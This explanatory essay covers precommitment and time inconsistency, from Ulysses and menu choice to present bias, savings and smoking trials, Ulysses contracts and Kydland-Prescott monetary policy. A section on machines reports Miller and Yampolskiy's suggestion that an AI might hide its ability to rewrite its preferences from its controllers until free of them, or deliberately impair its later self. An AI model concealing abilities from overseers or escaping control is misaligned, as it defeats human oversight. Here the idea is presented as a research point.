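# Precommitment and Time Inconsistency: Why Capable Agents Bind Themselves

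## Why an agent would give up options

Precommitment, or commitment for short, is a step an agent takes now to remove one of its later options, or to make that option less attractive, so that the agent will carry out a plan. People do this when they put savings into an account they can't withdraw from until a set date. Governments do it when they write a promise to inventors into patent law.

In the twelfth book of Homer's *Odyssey* (A. T. Murray's 1919 translation), the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) that his ship must pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to a meadow heaped with the bones of earlier visitors. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the crew should tie him hand and foot to the mast, and add more rope if he begs them to let him go. Ulysses tells the crew the plan. When the song begins, he longs to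 stay and signals with his brows for them to untie him, but two of them tighten the knots. Once the ship is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and free him.

So the crew has two orders from one captain and obeys the older one. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, puts this to his graduate students as a question: how do the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust? Ordinarily a captain's later order cancels an earlier one. Here the earlier order mentioned the later one and settled in advance what it should count for. (The wax helps too. It is hard to talk round a crew that cannot hear.)

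### Why losing an option should not help

More options are usually better than fewer, so it is odd that a capable agent would want to give any up. *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), a chapter by the social theorist Jon Elster, accepts that most people would rather have more money, more possible jobs and earlier rewards, and then argues for exceptions.

Consider an agent that chooses in two steps, first a set of options and then one option from the set. If its preferences are stable and nobody else reacts to what it does or might do, a set is worth as much to it as the best option in the set, so removing options never helps. *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) uses the example of a woman who picks a restaurant in the morning and a dish at noon. Suppose a vegetarian dish is worth 5 to her and a hamburger 3. A restaurant that serves both is worth 5, because she will order the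 vegetarian dish there. Removing the hamburger from the menu leaves the restaurant's value at 5, while removing the vegetarian dish lowers it to 3.

Other figures would give the same result. If u(x) is the worth of an option x, the worth of a menu A is

W(A) = the maximum of u(x) over all x in A,

and the maximum over part of a menu can never exceed the maximum over the whole. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, a survey of the theory, state the consequence as an axiom: if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then adding B's options to A leaves the worth of A unchanged.

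Uncertainty strengthens the case against giving up options. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the vegetarian dish is bad today and worth only 1, and the woman will find out at the table before she orders. The vegetarian restaurant is now worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 on average. The restaurant with both dishes is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6, because she can fall back on the hamburger. An agent like this would sometimes pay to keep an option, but never to lose one.

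(This does assume that the agent ranks uncertain prospects by their average worth, weighted by probability, which is the rule that theorists call expected utility. Agents who rank them in some other way may pay to avoid free information or a wider choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* points out.)

### Two ways the puzzle dissolves

The lunch argument holds only if the woman has the same preferences at noon as in the morning and nobody else cares what is on her menu. If either condition fails, an agent can gain by losing an option.

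Ulysses does not have stable preferences. Verbeek's *Rational Self-Commitment* (2007) retells his story with a man who walks home from the office past his favourite bar. At the office he prefers dinner and a good night's sleep, but he foresees that he will prefer a beer when his friends call to him from the bar. Using the same figures as before, let going home be worth 5 to him at the office and the bar 3, with the two values reversed at the door of the bar. The street that passes the bar leaves him both options, but he will choose the bar when he reaches it. Judged by his preferences at the office, that street is therefore worth only 3, while a street with no bar is worth 5. He should take the street with no bar even if the detour reduces its value by 1.

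The walker forecasts his own behaviour correctly and chooses what he prefers each time, so he has not reasoned badly at any point. Verbeek distinguishes this from weakness of will, in which a man enters the bar against his own better judgment. On Verbeek's account, Elster is addressing foreseen changes of preference when he tells even a rational agent to arrange some outside restraint.

Temptation is a related reason to give up options. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a diner craves a hamburger by noon and finds it unpleasant to resist and order the vegetarian dish. If resisting lowers her payoff by 1, a restaurant serving both dishes is worth 4 to her, compared with 5 for a vegetarian restaurant and 3 for a hamburger stand. Her preferences do not change in this model, but having the hamburger on the menu makes her worse off even if she doesn't order it.

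Some people do choose the shorter menu, though fewer do when they have to pay for it. Lipman and Pesendorfer describe an experiment in which the economist Marco Casari offered subjects $100 on one date or $110 on a later one. About 65% reversed their choice, taking the $100 when it was close and the $110 when both dates were further off. Of these, 61.5% chose to commit to the later payment when committing was free, and 17.9% did when it cost $2.

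The other reason to give up an option requires no change of preference, only that other people choose first and forecast what the agent will do. Suppose a teacher announces an exam so that her students will study. Their studying is worth 5 to her, and marking the exam takes away 1. By the morning of the exam, the students have either studied or not, so she is better off by 1 if she cancels. The students expect this, so they don't study, she cancels, and she ends up with 0. If an outside board runs the exam and she can't cancel it, but she still does the marking, the students study, the exam goes ahead, and she ends up with 4.

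The lunch argument fails because it holds everything else fixed when an option disappears. Once the students have acted, the teacher loses nothing by having more options, but how they act depends on which options they expect her to have. Her favorite outcome, worth 5, is that they study and she then cancels, but she will never get it if the students forecast well. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) built their case for rules in economic policy on this point. They wrote that economic planning is "not a game against nature but, rather, a game against rational ...".

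The ropes would have held Ulysses whether or not the Sirens noticed them, but the teacher's commitment helps her only if the students know about it before they decide whether to study. If she bound herself in secret, they would not study, the exam would go ahead, and she would end up with −1.

The power to bind oneself is valuable, and Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, gives the usual reason that whoever can commit can always commit to what they would have done anyway. This doesn't mean that fewer options are better as a rule, and a particular commitment can still turn out badly. Hancart mainly studies settings where the power to commit is worth nothing.

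### Predictable and credible

*Discretion*, or case-by-case judgment, means choosing whatever is best in the situation at each moment. A *binding rule* is a policy that an agent fixes in advance and will follow even when departing from it would look better at the time. The rule can prescribe different acts for different circumstances, provided it specifies those circumstances in advance. Barro (1984), in *Rules versus Discretion*, describes both as contracts. A person with full discretion promises only to do whatever best serves his aims when the time comes, and Barro remarks that such promises are easy to enforce. A *commitment device* is whatever binds the agent, such as a rope, a detour, a deposit, a statute or an examination board.

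Such devices are useful because of *time inconsistency*. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when the agent makes it but stops being best by the time the agent has to carry it out, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. A family's plan for a picnic is not time-inconsistent if they stay at home because of unexpected rain, since the rain is new information. The walker and the teacher learn nothing new, and either could have said at the outset exactly when the plan would stop being the best choice.

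*Predictability* is how well others can forecast what an agent will do, whether or not they like the forecast. *Credibility* is narrower. An agent is credible when others have good reason to believe it will keep a promise even if it would by then gain from breaking it. The teacher who is free to cancel is predictable but not credible, because every student knows she will cancel and so nobody believes her announcement.

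*Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of that year's economics prize, describes a government in the same position. Its simplest model contains no uncertainty, so citizens foresee policy perfectly. If the government cannot bind itself but announces the policy it would have chosen if it could, citizens will not believe the announcement. They can work out that the government will later do better by going back on it.

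Making an agent easier to forecast therefore does not make it credible, and may leave it worse off. If the students were poor forecasters, the teacher could fool them into studying and get her payoff of 5, at least once. Credibility also does not require much predictability, because it applies to a particular promise, and the rest of the agent's behavior can be unpredictable. When the outside board runs the exam, the students cannot predict the questions, but they all believe there will be an exam.

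### Agents that make no mistakes

Many familiar arguments for rules assume that decision-makers err. Milton Friedman's 1948 case for monetary rules, as Kydland and Prescott describe it, depended on ignorance of when and how strongly policy takes effect. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, adds that rules that are hard to change protect the public from misguided, greedy or short-sighted officials. She suspects that many of the biggest policy blunders come from incompetence or pressure groups rather than time inconsistency. She may well be right about governments, but these arguments weaken as the decision-maker improves, and they don't apply to one with no such faults.

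Before 1977, that argument seemed to settle the question. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy*, a survey of the debate, describes the objection that advocates of rules could not answer: a central bank with discretion could always adopt any desirable policy. This objection applies the restaurant menu argument to a central bank.

The objection does not resolve the teacher's problem, because she knew everything relevant and made no error. Kydland and Prescott likewise assume a fixed, agreed goal and a policymaker who knows the timing and size of the effects of policy, yet choosing the best act each time still gives a worse result than a rule could. Barro concludes that even a smart, benevolent policymaker will probably want the ability to make binding promises. Extra skill does not remove this need. If anything, the better people understand how an agent chooses, the less likely they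 are to believe a promise it will later want to break.

Changing preferences are a less convincing reason for a faultless agent to bind itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, some philosophers deny that Ulysses is a model of rationality. He makes the best of a change he can foresee, but if his preferences had been stable, he would have sailed past the Sirens unbound and avoided the humiliation. We can at least imagine building an agent whose preferences never change in this way. The teacher has no comparable flaw to fix, which is why the argument from other people's forecasts applies most strongly to very capable agents.

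### AI agents and the law

In decision theory, an agent is anyone or anything that chooses. In law, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, the *principal*. Under the common-law definition given in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), the principal agrees that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, with power to affect the principal's legal relations, for instance by signing a contract. An *AI agent* is a software system that carries out tasks for someone by choosing and taking steps itself, such as planning and booking a holiday, rather than only answering questions. It is an agent in the decision-theory sense and resembles one in the legal sense, though the paper argues against applying agency law to software directly.

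A *law-following AI* is an AI agent designed to serve its principal but to refuse acts that would break a specified body of law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates this proposal, which legal scholars made the same year, and stresses that the agent should refuse even when the illegal act would serve its principal's interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) draws on the duties of human agents to reach much the same rule, that developers should train an AI agent to be loyal to its principal except where an act would violate the law. Such an agent has fewer options than one that weighs each illegal act on its merits. A good record of forecasting what the agent does would not be enough to establish whether this restriction gives other people better reason to believe its promises.

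## Binding oneself against a later change of preference

The walker who takes the long way home to avoid a bar foresees a single change of mind. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) showed that a plan for a whole lifetime can fail in the same way. Strotz imagines a person with a fixed stock of goods who decides today how much to consume in each coming year, but is free to revise the plan at any time. He concludes that this person will usually abandon the plan, even if his wants and means turn out exactly as he expected.

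The cause is discounting, or valuing a pleasure less because it lies in the future. Strotz considers how much someone values drinking champagne next September 26. As the day approaches, that value stays the same if it depends on the date being his birthday, but it changes, and probably rises, if it depends on the day being months away.

Only one way of discounting by distance leaves a plan intact. Let λ(n) be the weight a person gives to a pleasure n years away, with λ(0) = 1. In 1956 he weighs 1957 against 1958 in the ratio λ(1) to λ(2). When 1957 arrives, the same two years stand in the ratio λ(0) to λ(1). He will confirm his old plan if the ratios are equal, and since this must hold for every later pair of years too, each weight has to be the same fraction k of the one before it:

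λ(n) = kⁿ.

Economists call this exponential discounting. Strotz saw no reason why people should discount this way from the start. He supposed that most of us overvalue whatever comes soon, and that parents and social pressure either train us out of it or teach us to act as if we didn't.

### A task that always looks better tomorrow

The usual way to write down this overvaluing is the present-bias model, also called the beta-delta model. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968, and David Laibson made it popular with a 1997 paper on saving. If u₀ is what the agent enjoys or suffers now, u₁ what it will enjoy or suffer tomorrow, and so on, then the agent judges the whole stream by

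U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

Here δ is the ordinary exponential discount factor, and β, a number between 0 and 1, further reduces the value of everything after the present. When β = 1, the agent keeps its plans.

Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, and take a task that lowers the agent's utility by 6 on the day the agent does it and raises it by 10 the day after. A day ahead, both effects are in the future, so β halves both and the agent values the task at 0.5 × (−6 + 10) = 2. On the day itself, β halves only the later benefit, so the agent values the task at −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 and now prefers to skip it.

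A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that its preferences will change. It plans to do a task tomorrow, finds the next day that it would rather not, and, if the task can wait, plans to do it the day after. It may put the task off forever, sincerely intending each time to do it. Strotz called this the "mañana effect".

A *sophisticated* agent knows its own β. It can see that without some outside restraint it won't do the task, so the plan is worth 0 to it, against 2 if something will hold it to the plan. It will therefore pay up to 2 today to be bound. If the bill arrives on the day of the task, the agent discounts the price by half as well, and will agree to pay as much as 4. (Anyone selling commitments should send the invoice later.)

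An agent can also bind itself without losing that much, by setting a fine for skipping the task. If the fine is due immediately, it has to be above 1, so that the agent prefers losing 1 by working to losing more by skipping. If the fine is due a day later, it has to be above 2. A sophisticated agent that sets its own fine correctly never pays it.

Strotz also describes what such an agent can do if it cannot bind itself. It can rule out every plan it would later abandon and choose the best of the rest, which Strotz calls consistent planning. Suppose a smaller task costs 1 and pays 4. Planned a day ahead, it is worth 1.5, and on the day it is still worth −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent will do it. If the agent has time for only one task, it should plan on the small one. Being bound to the large one would then add only 0.5.

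Foresight does not always change behavior. Pollak proved in 1968 that naive and sophisticated people save the same amount if their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what they consume.

### What counts as binding oneself

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster set out conditions for self-binding. The agent must make one decision in order to raise the chance of carrying out another later. A smoker who throws away her cigarettes so that she can't smoke on the train has bound herself, but one who forgets them at home has not. The later options must not include all the original ones, so saving money to have more choices does not count. Binding must be easier than the act it is meant to secure, or attempting it would not help the agent. It must also be an act rather than an omission.

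Elster's most disputed condition is that the act must set up a causal process in the outside world. This excludes merely making up one's mind, which he thought usually had little effect on people who needed help. Other philosophers think a resolution can bind by itself. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that the condition doesn't fit one of the most familiar cases, a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. Unlike a mechanism, the friend has to decide at midnight whether to hand the keys back. She might reasonably do so if, say, the drinker's child has fallen ill and nobody else can drive.

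Ulysses' crew are in the same position as the friend, so it would be odd to say that he hadn't bound himself. It seems better to accept that people can serve as commitment devices and that they will still use their own judgment. Whether this is a defect depends on how well the agent could have foreseen the circumstances.

In 1979 Elster presented self-binding as the main technique for dealing with weakness of will. Ulysses was not fully rational but knew it, and achieved indirectly what a rational person would have done directly. By 2000, in *Ulysses Revisited*, Elster had added to the reasons for self-binding. People may bind themselves against passion, a change of preference, or time inconsistency, which can come from present bias or from the way other people respond to them. Inconsistency of the second kind affects perfectly rational people too, so self-binding was no longer a sign of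 weakness. He still held that some part of an individual is in charge and can plan for the rest, and partly for that reason he withdrew his earlier suggestion that constitutions bind a society in the same way.

Elster's devices let an agent remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. Seneca gives an example of the last. After the civil war, Julius Caesar found letters that apparently hostile or neutral men had written to his rival Pompey, and he burned them because he preferred not to risk becoming angry. In 1979 Elster thought that removing an option was usually impossible or too expensive, and that people did better by attaching a penalty to it while trying to change their own tastes. A man who tells his friends that he has given up smoking can still smoke, but they will make sarcastic remarks if he does.

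### Trials with savers and smokers

Sophisticated agents should be willing to accept a restriction whose only benefit is that it binds them later. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients, and the questions included a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later, asked once for near dates and again for distant ones. They then offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked deposits until the client reached a date or savings total they had chosen. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account.

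Of these clients, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Most chose a date rather than a target sum, though a sum is probably the stronger commitment, since a client who stops depositing can't get the money back. Ashraf and colleagues point out that she could borrow the missing amount from a friend for five minutes, but they found no sign that anyone had. The bank also sold clients a small locked coin box and kept the key. Of the 202 clients, 167 bought one, although the box was easy to break.

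After a year, average balances had risen by 411 pesos more among clients offered the account, including those who turned it down, than in the control group. That was about $8, but it equaled 81% of what these clients had held in the bank before the trial. Women whose answers showed present bias were more likely to open the account, and the pattern among men was similar but too weak to rule out chance. This link supports the theory fairly directly, because people who answered inconsistently out of carelessness would have no reason to want a lock. However, the trial measured bank balances, and higher balances alone do not show that clients were better off.

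Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a harsher contract. The smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered the contract accepted, but the whole group offered it was 3 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. If the offer had no effect on those who refused, this means that the contract raised the chance of quitting by about 27 points among those who signed (3 divided by 0.11). (Karlan was president of a company that sells commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board, as the paper discloses.)

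Even so, J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarizes such trials, reports that 66% of the smokers who signed failed to quit. It adds that deposit collectors also visited some of them frequently, and nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits. The trial also tested cards that were meant to help smokers manage cravings but didn't commit them to anything. More than 99% of those offered the cards took them, but the cards had no effect on quitting.

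A person who signs a commitment contract and then breaks it, as some of the smokers did, may end up worse off than if she had never signed. Innovations for Poverty Action's *When Commitment Fails* (2014) summarizes a trial by the economist Anett John, also in the Philippines, in which clients agreed to save by installments and chose their own penalty for missing them. Savings rose substantially on average. But many clients overestimated their self-control, chose penalties too small to make them save, and then missed installments and paid the penalty. In the version John published in 2020, 55% of clients defaulted.

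The earlier task shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent's β is 0.5 but the agent believes β is 0.6. It expects the task to be worth −6 + 0.6 × 10 = 0 on the day, so it thinks even a tiny fine will be enough and signs up for a fine of 0.5 to be safe. On the day, doing the task is worth −1 and skipping it costs 0.5, so the agent skips the task and pays the fine. A fully naive agent would see no need for a contract and so would pay no fine, while a fully sophisticated agent would insist on a fine above 1, which is enough to make it do the task.

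### Why few people buy commitments

Most people in these trials turned the offer down, and most of those who reversed their choice in Casari's experiment declined to commit once it cost money. Strotz, who anticipated this, asked why people don't bind themselves more often and answered that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities.

Suppose the agent in the example might be ill on the day, which would raise the cost of the task from 6 to 20, and the commitment makes no exception for illness. Seen from a day ahead, being forced to do the task while ill is worth 0.5 × (−20 + 10) = −5. If the chance of illness is one in five, the commitment is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6, down from 2. If the chance is three in ten, it is worth −0.1, and the agent should refuse it even for free. The Philippine savings account did make exceptions for medical emergencies, a death in the family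 and moving away, each of which required documents, but nobody had used them after six months.

Some people refuse commitment devices because they are naive about their present bias, and others because they have none. Many more already have another way to commit themselves. Ashraf and colleagues mention mortgages, savings clubs and letting the tax office withhold too much. Strotz had his nine-month academic salary paid over twelve months, though this meant forgoing interest.

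Commitments that people do buy may also be badly designed. A year's gym membership is a common example, because once paid, the fee is gone whether or not the member goes. Paglieri (2012), in *Ulysses' will*, treats paying in advance as a weak form of precommitment and suggests making part of the payment refundable if the person follows through. The smokers' deposit worked this way. Low demand for commitments is therefore poor evidence either that people lack self-control problems or that they are all naive about them.

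### Which self has authority

Strotz denied that economics could settle whether a person's earlier self should be obeyed over the later one. We have so far assumed that it should, which is easy to accept in the example because the agent gives the 6 and the 10 equal weight a day ahead and gives one of them more weight only on the day. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers in which the eldest controls the family estate and one brother dies each year, the eldest first. Each head of the family might like to restrict what the next can do, but it isn't obvious why anyone else should help him.

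As a rule of thumb, Strotz would still trust a man to decide how to divide his spending between 1960 and 1970 if the arrangement didn't begin for a couple of years, because neither date would then be close enough to distort the man's judgment. He was more worried about commitments that bring pleasure now and leave the burden for later, such as selling oneself into bondage.

Paglieri proposes a different standard, choosing whatever is best on average for all of a person's successive selves. This takes the later self into account, but someone still has to decide how much weight each self gets.

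Neither proposal settles what to do if the later self knows more. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals who will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. In middle age he does beg her. Comfort may have corrupted him, or he may have learned something about land reform. He isn't ill or confused, and his change of preference isn't temporary like that of Ulysses, which ends once his ship has passed the Sirens.

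Psychiatry offers a real case with higher stakes. Seneca wrote of people who had lost control of themselves in earlier illnesses and so gave orders that nobody should obey them when they were sick. A modern *self-binding directive*, often called a Ulysses contract, is a document in which someone with a recurring mental illness asks clinicians to treat her during a future episode even if she objects at the time. Someone with bipolar disorder may sign one because she knows that when she becomes manic she will spend her savings, feel better than ever and refuse to go to hospital.

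Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analyzed written answers from 565 people in the United Kingdom who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% favored self-binding directives, and most of those in favor said it was because illness distorts their thinking in a recognizable way. About 12% rejected the idea. Some of them worried about human rights or how the directives would work in practice, and some said that their thinking when unwell was valid too.

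Respondents to a survey like this chose to take part and are mostly well when they answer, so their answers mainly reflect the views of the self that does the binding. But those who have recovered from several episodes have experienced both states, so their opinions should count for more than those of people who are only predicting.

Approval after the fact has its own weakness as evidence. Elster noticed, when writing about raising children, that almost any upbringing will produce adults who approve of it if it goes on long enough. A commitment that changes the person it binds could likewise produce the approval used to justify it. That worry applies less to the survey, since British law made no special provision for such directives and few of the respondents can have lived under one.

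The case for obeying the earlier self is therefore strongest when the change is temporary, the person has been through it before, and she later regains her original judgment. Ulysses meets the first and last conditions and has Circe's warning in place of past experience. The Russian nobleman meets none of them. In practice, someone also has to decide whether an episode has begun. A manic patient and a healthy one who has changed her mind may both say that they feel fine, so a good directive describes the signs of an episode.

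### Machines with time-inconsistent preferences

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, argue that an artificial general intelligence (a machine with abilities at least as broad as a person's) could well have time-inconsistent preferences, as people do. Rationality in the economists' sense requires consistent preferences at any one time but does not require agreeing with one's past self. Exponential discounting is only one form among many, so a machine whose goals emerge unpredictably from its code will very probably discount in some other way. If its designers copy human preferences, they may copy the inconsistency too.

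In one example, a machine multiplies the value of a payment t days away by 1/(1 + t). On Monday, it values 16 on Tuesday at 16/2 = 8 and 30 on Wednesday at 30/3 = 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at only 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, give a more surprising reason to expect this. They argue that a properly forward-looking agent cares about its overall well-being on each future day, including how it will feel that day about the days after it, and that any such agent must be time-inconsistent. For example, suppose Monday's well-being is Monday's pleasure plus half of Tuesday's well-being and a quarter of Wednesday's, Tuesday's well-being is Tuesday's pleasure plus half of Wednesday's well-being, and Wednesday's well-being is just Wednesday's pleasure. Wednesday's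 pleasure then counts toward Monday's well-being twice, a quarter directly and a quarter through Tuesday's well-being, for a total weight of one half, the same as Tuesday's pleasure. On Tuesday, however, Tuesday's pleasure counts for twice as much as Wednesday's. These are the weights of an agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

A machine might solve this problem by rewriting its own preferences, which people mostly cannot do. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it could change its weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday it still values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it waits for the 30. It also has no wish to undo the change, because its preferences still match those it had on Monday.

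They list several reasons why a machine might not do this. Its designers may have locked its preferences, or it may dislike changing them. It may have something more urgent to do, or may want to hide the ability from the people who control it until it is free of them. It may have trouble measuring m if it expects to travel near the speed of light. It may also find it easier to bind its later self in another way.

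The model applies to any machine that discounts in this way, but only to those. Miller and Yampolskiy argue without experiments and assume a machine that maximizes a definite utility function over time. A present-day AI agent that books holidays has no such function written into it, and only tests can show how well it keeps to its plans. An agent that works for a principal also needn't have any well-being of its own to discount, which weakens the reason Galperti and Strulovici give. Designers may be able to choose a machine's preferences, which nobody could do for Ulysses, and Miller and Yampolskiy urge them to choose time-consistent ones.

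The question of authority is harder for machines, because a later version may well be more capable than the earlier one. Miller and Yampolskiy consider a machine that reduces its future self's intelligence or corrupts its information, so that the later self, knowing it has become the worse judge, defers to the earlier plan. A patient who writes a psychiatric directive expects an impairment she would avoid if she could, whereas this machine would impair itself deliberately so that its later self obeys. They point out that the method is dangerous and that it fails if the later self could face too many situations for the earlier self to give instructions for each.

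## Why choosing the best act each time can give a worse result

The teacher who cancels her exam has a problem because her students forecast what she will do, not because her preferences change. Governments have the same problem with the public's forecasts. Kydland and Prescott proved this after setting out to show that economic planners could use optimal control theory, a mathematical method for steering a system such as a rocket, even when the public forecasts policy well. With this method, the planner picks the best act at each moment given the system's current state, and assumes that later acts will be picked in the same way. Kydland and Prescott saw early on that this did not produce the best result in an economy, but thought the problem was minor. Criticism from the economist Christopher Sims made them reconsider, and they eventually rejected the method.

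### Friedman's argument from ignorance

The best-known earlier case for rules had a different basis. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, proposed that the US government set tax rates and the terms of unemployment relief in advance and leave them alone, instead of responding to booms and slumps case by case. In a slump, tax receipts would automatically fall and relief payments would rise, and the government would cover the deficit by creating money. In a boom, the reverse would happen. Officials would still choose a target for national income, but perhaps only every five or ten years.

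Friedman's main worry about discretion was delay. Officials have to notice that the economy needs help, then act, then wait for the action to work. Suppose a slump lasts twelve months, and officials take four months to recognize it and three more to change tax rates, which then take six months to affect spending. The help arrives in month thirteen, when the economy is already recovering, and adds to the next boom. Friedman's automatic scheme removes the delay in noticing and shortens the delay in acting, but can do little about the wait for results. He admitted that if this wait was long and variable enough, even his scheme could make fluctuations worse, but he thought it would probably do less harm than discretion.

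Friedman recommended the scheme for its "minimum reliance on uncertain and untested knowledge". He doubted that anyone would think it ideal if economists understood business fluctuations much better. With good enough forecasts, officials could see a slump coming and act before it began.

In one passage, Friedman came close to the argument that Kydland and Prescott later made. He wrote that if businesses were confident that the government would reach a simple goal, such as stable prices, they would behave in ways that made the goal much easier to reach. But he thought economists should judge a proposal mainly by its direct effects, not by the psychological climate it might create. Kydland and Prescott based their argument on the indirect effects that Friedman had set aside.

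### A policy that is best at every step

Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on a measure S of how well society is doing. Their simplest example has two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be what the government does in the first and second periods, and x₁ and x₂ what everyone else does. People's decisions in the first period depend on g₂ as well as g₁, because people forecast g₂ and act on that forecast. In this example, their forecast is right.

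Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if each act in it is the best one available when the time comes. In choosing each act, the government takes as given what people have already decided and knows that it will choose its later acts in the same way. A government that uses discretion and makes no mistakes follows a consistent policy. The *optimal* policy is the one that gives the highest S if the government chooses both acts at the start and sticks to them.

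(The vocabulary can mislead. Here the consistent policy is usually the worse one, and the optimal plan is the one that suffers from time inconsistency. Buol and Vaughan (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion*, an explainer from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, use "time-consistent" for the good outcome instead.)

The two policies differ in how the government sets g₂. Write ∂S/∂g₂ for the amount by which S changes when g₂ rises slightly and everything else stays fixed, and write X₁ and X₂ for the ways in which people's decisions respond to policy. A government with discretion sets g₂ in the second period. It keeps raising g₂ until a little more would do no further good, which happens when

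∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) = 0.

The left side adds the direct effect of the act to its effect through what people do in the second period. A government that could fix g₂ at the start would instead want

∂S/∂g₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂g₂) + (∂X₁/∂g₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on other people's earlier choices. Its first factor, ∂X₁/∂g₂, is how much people change their first-period choices when they expect slightly more g₂. The factor in square brackets is how much good that change does, both immediately and through its consequences in the second period.

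A government with discretion drops the extra term when it chooses g₂ in the second period. This is correct by then, because x₁ has already happened and g₂ can no longer change it. But people chose x₁ by forecasting g₂, so x₁ is always their response to the g₂ that the government later chooses.

Planning further ahead does not help. With more periods, the government can work backward from the last one, much as Strotz's consistent planner does, choosing its best act in each period given what it will do later. The result still falls short of the optimal plan.

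### Flood plains and patents

Kydland and Prescott's first example is a flood plain where society would be better off if nobody built houses. Suppose a house there is worth 3 more to its owner than a house elsewhere, floods would do 8 worth of damage to it, and levees to protect it would cost taxpayers 5.

If people have already built on the plain, society's net result per house is 3 − 5 = −2 with levees and 3 − 8 = −5 without them, so the government builds levees. Families foresee this and build on the plain, because each gains 3 while taxpayers in general bear the cost of the levees, and society loses 2 per house.

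If the government had bound itself never to build levees, a family would compare a gain of 3 with a loss of 8 and build somewhere else. Society would end up at 0, and the government would never have to stand by while houses flooded. An announcement without a binding rule would change nothing, because families know what the government will prefer once the houses are there. (Each family does need to expect neighbors. The army is unlikely to build a levee for one house.)

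Kydland and Prescott mention that the government could also ban building on the plain, which would restrict the families but not the government. But if officials would later be unwilling to demolish a house built despite the ban, the same problem arises in enforcing it.

Buol and Vaughan use disaster relief as their example instead of levees. Officials announce that flood victims will get no help, people build anyway, and after the flood, television pictures of rooftops in the water lead to full compensation. Bank supervisors can face the same problem. They may announce that they will close any bank whose owners' stake falls below 5% of its assets, but once a bank's does, closing it is expensive and letting it carry on looks better. Bankers who expect this have less reason to keep that stake high.

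The other example is patents. Once someone has invented a drug, the public does best if any company may copy it. So, as Barro describes, a policymaker not bound by past commitments would cancel every existing patent, supposedly "once and for all", and keep issuing new ones. Inventors would expect the new patents to be cancelled too, and fewer of them would invent.

Hardly anyone proposes to run patent policy this way. Economists ask how long a patent should last, weighing the encouragement it gives inventors against the higher prices buyers pay. They compare rules, including each rule's effect on what people will invent, rather than asking what to do about a drug that already exists. Kydland and Prescott chose the example because they thought the usual advice on inflation and unemployment, to do whatever is best in the current situation, was just as absurd as cancelling patents, but less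 obviously so.

### Four outcomes for a central bank

In their model, inflation creates jobs only when it is higher than expected. One explanation is that workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and unemployment falls. If prices rise exactly as expected, unemployment stays at what economists call its natural rate.

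Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put this into a simple formula. Let π be inflation in percent and πᵉ the inflation that the public expects. With one of their constants set to 1, society's loss is

½π² − b(π − πᵉ).

The term ½π² is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The rest is the benefit of surprise inflation, worth b for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Let b be 2. A negative loss is a gain.

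The public forms its expectation, πᵉ, before the central bank chooses inflation, π. Since πᵉ is already fixed, a small rise in inflation adds harm at rate π and benefit at rate 2. The bank therefore raises inflation until π = 2. It would do so whatever the public expected, so anyone who knows the formula can calculate the bank's choice.

If the public expects 0% inflation and the bank chooses 2%, the loss is ½ × 2² − 2 × 2 = −2. If the public expects 0% and gets it, both terms are zero, so the loss is 0. If the public expects 2% and gets it, there is no surprise and the loss is ½ × 2² = 2. If the public expects 2% but the bank chooses 0%, the inflation term is zero, but inflation is lower than expected, so the loss is −2 × (0 − 2) = 4.

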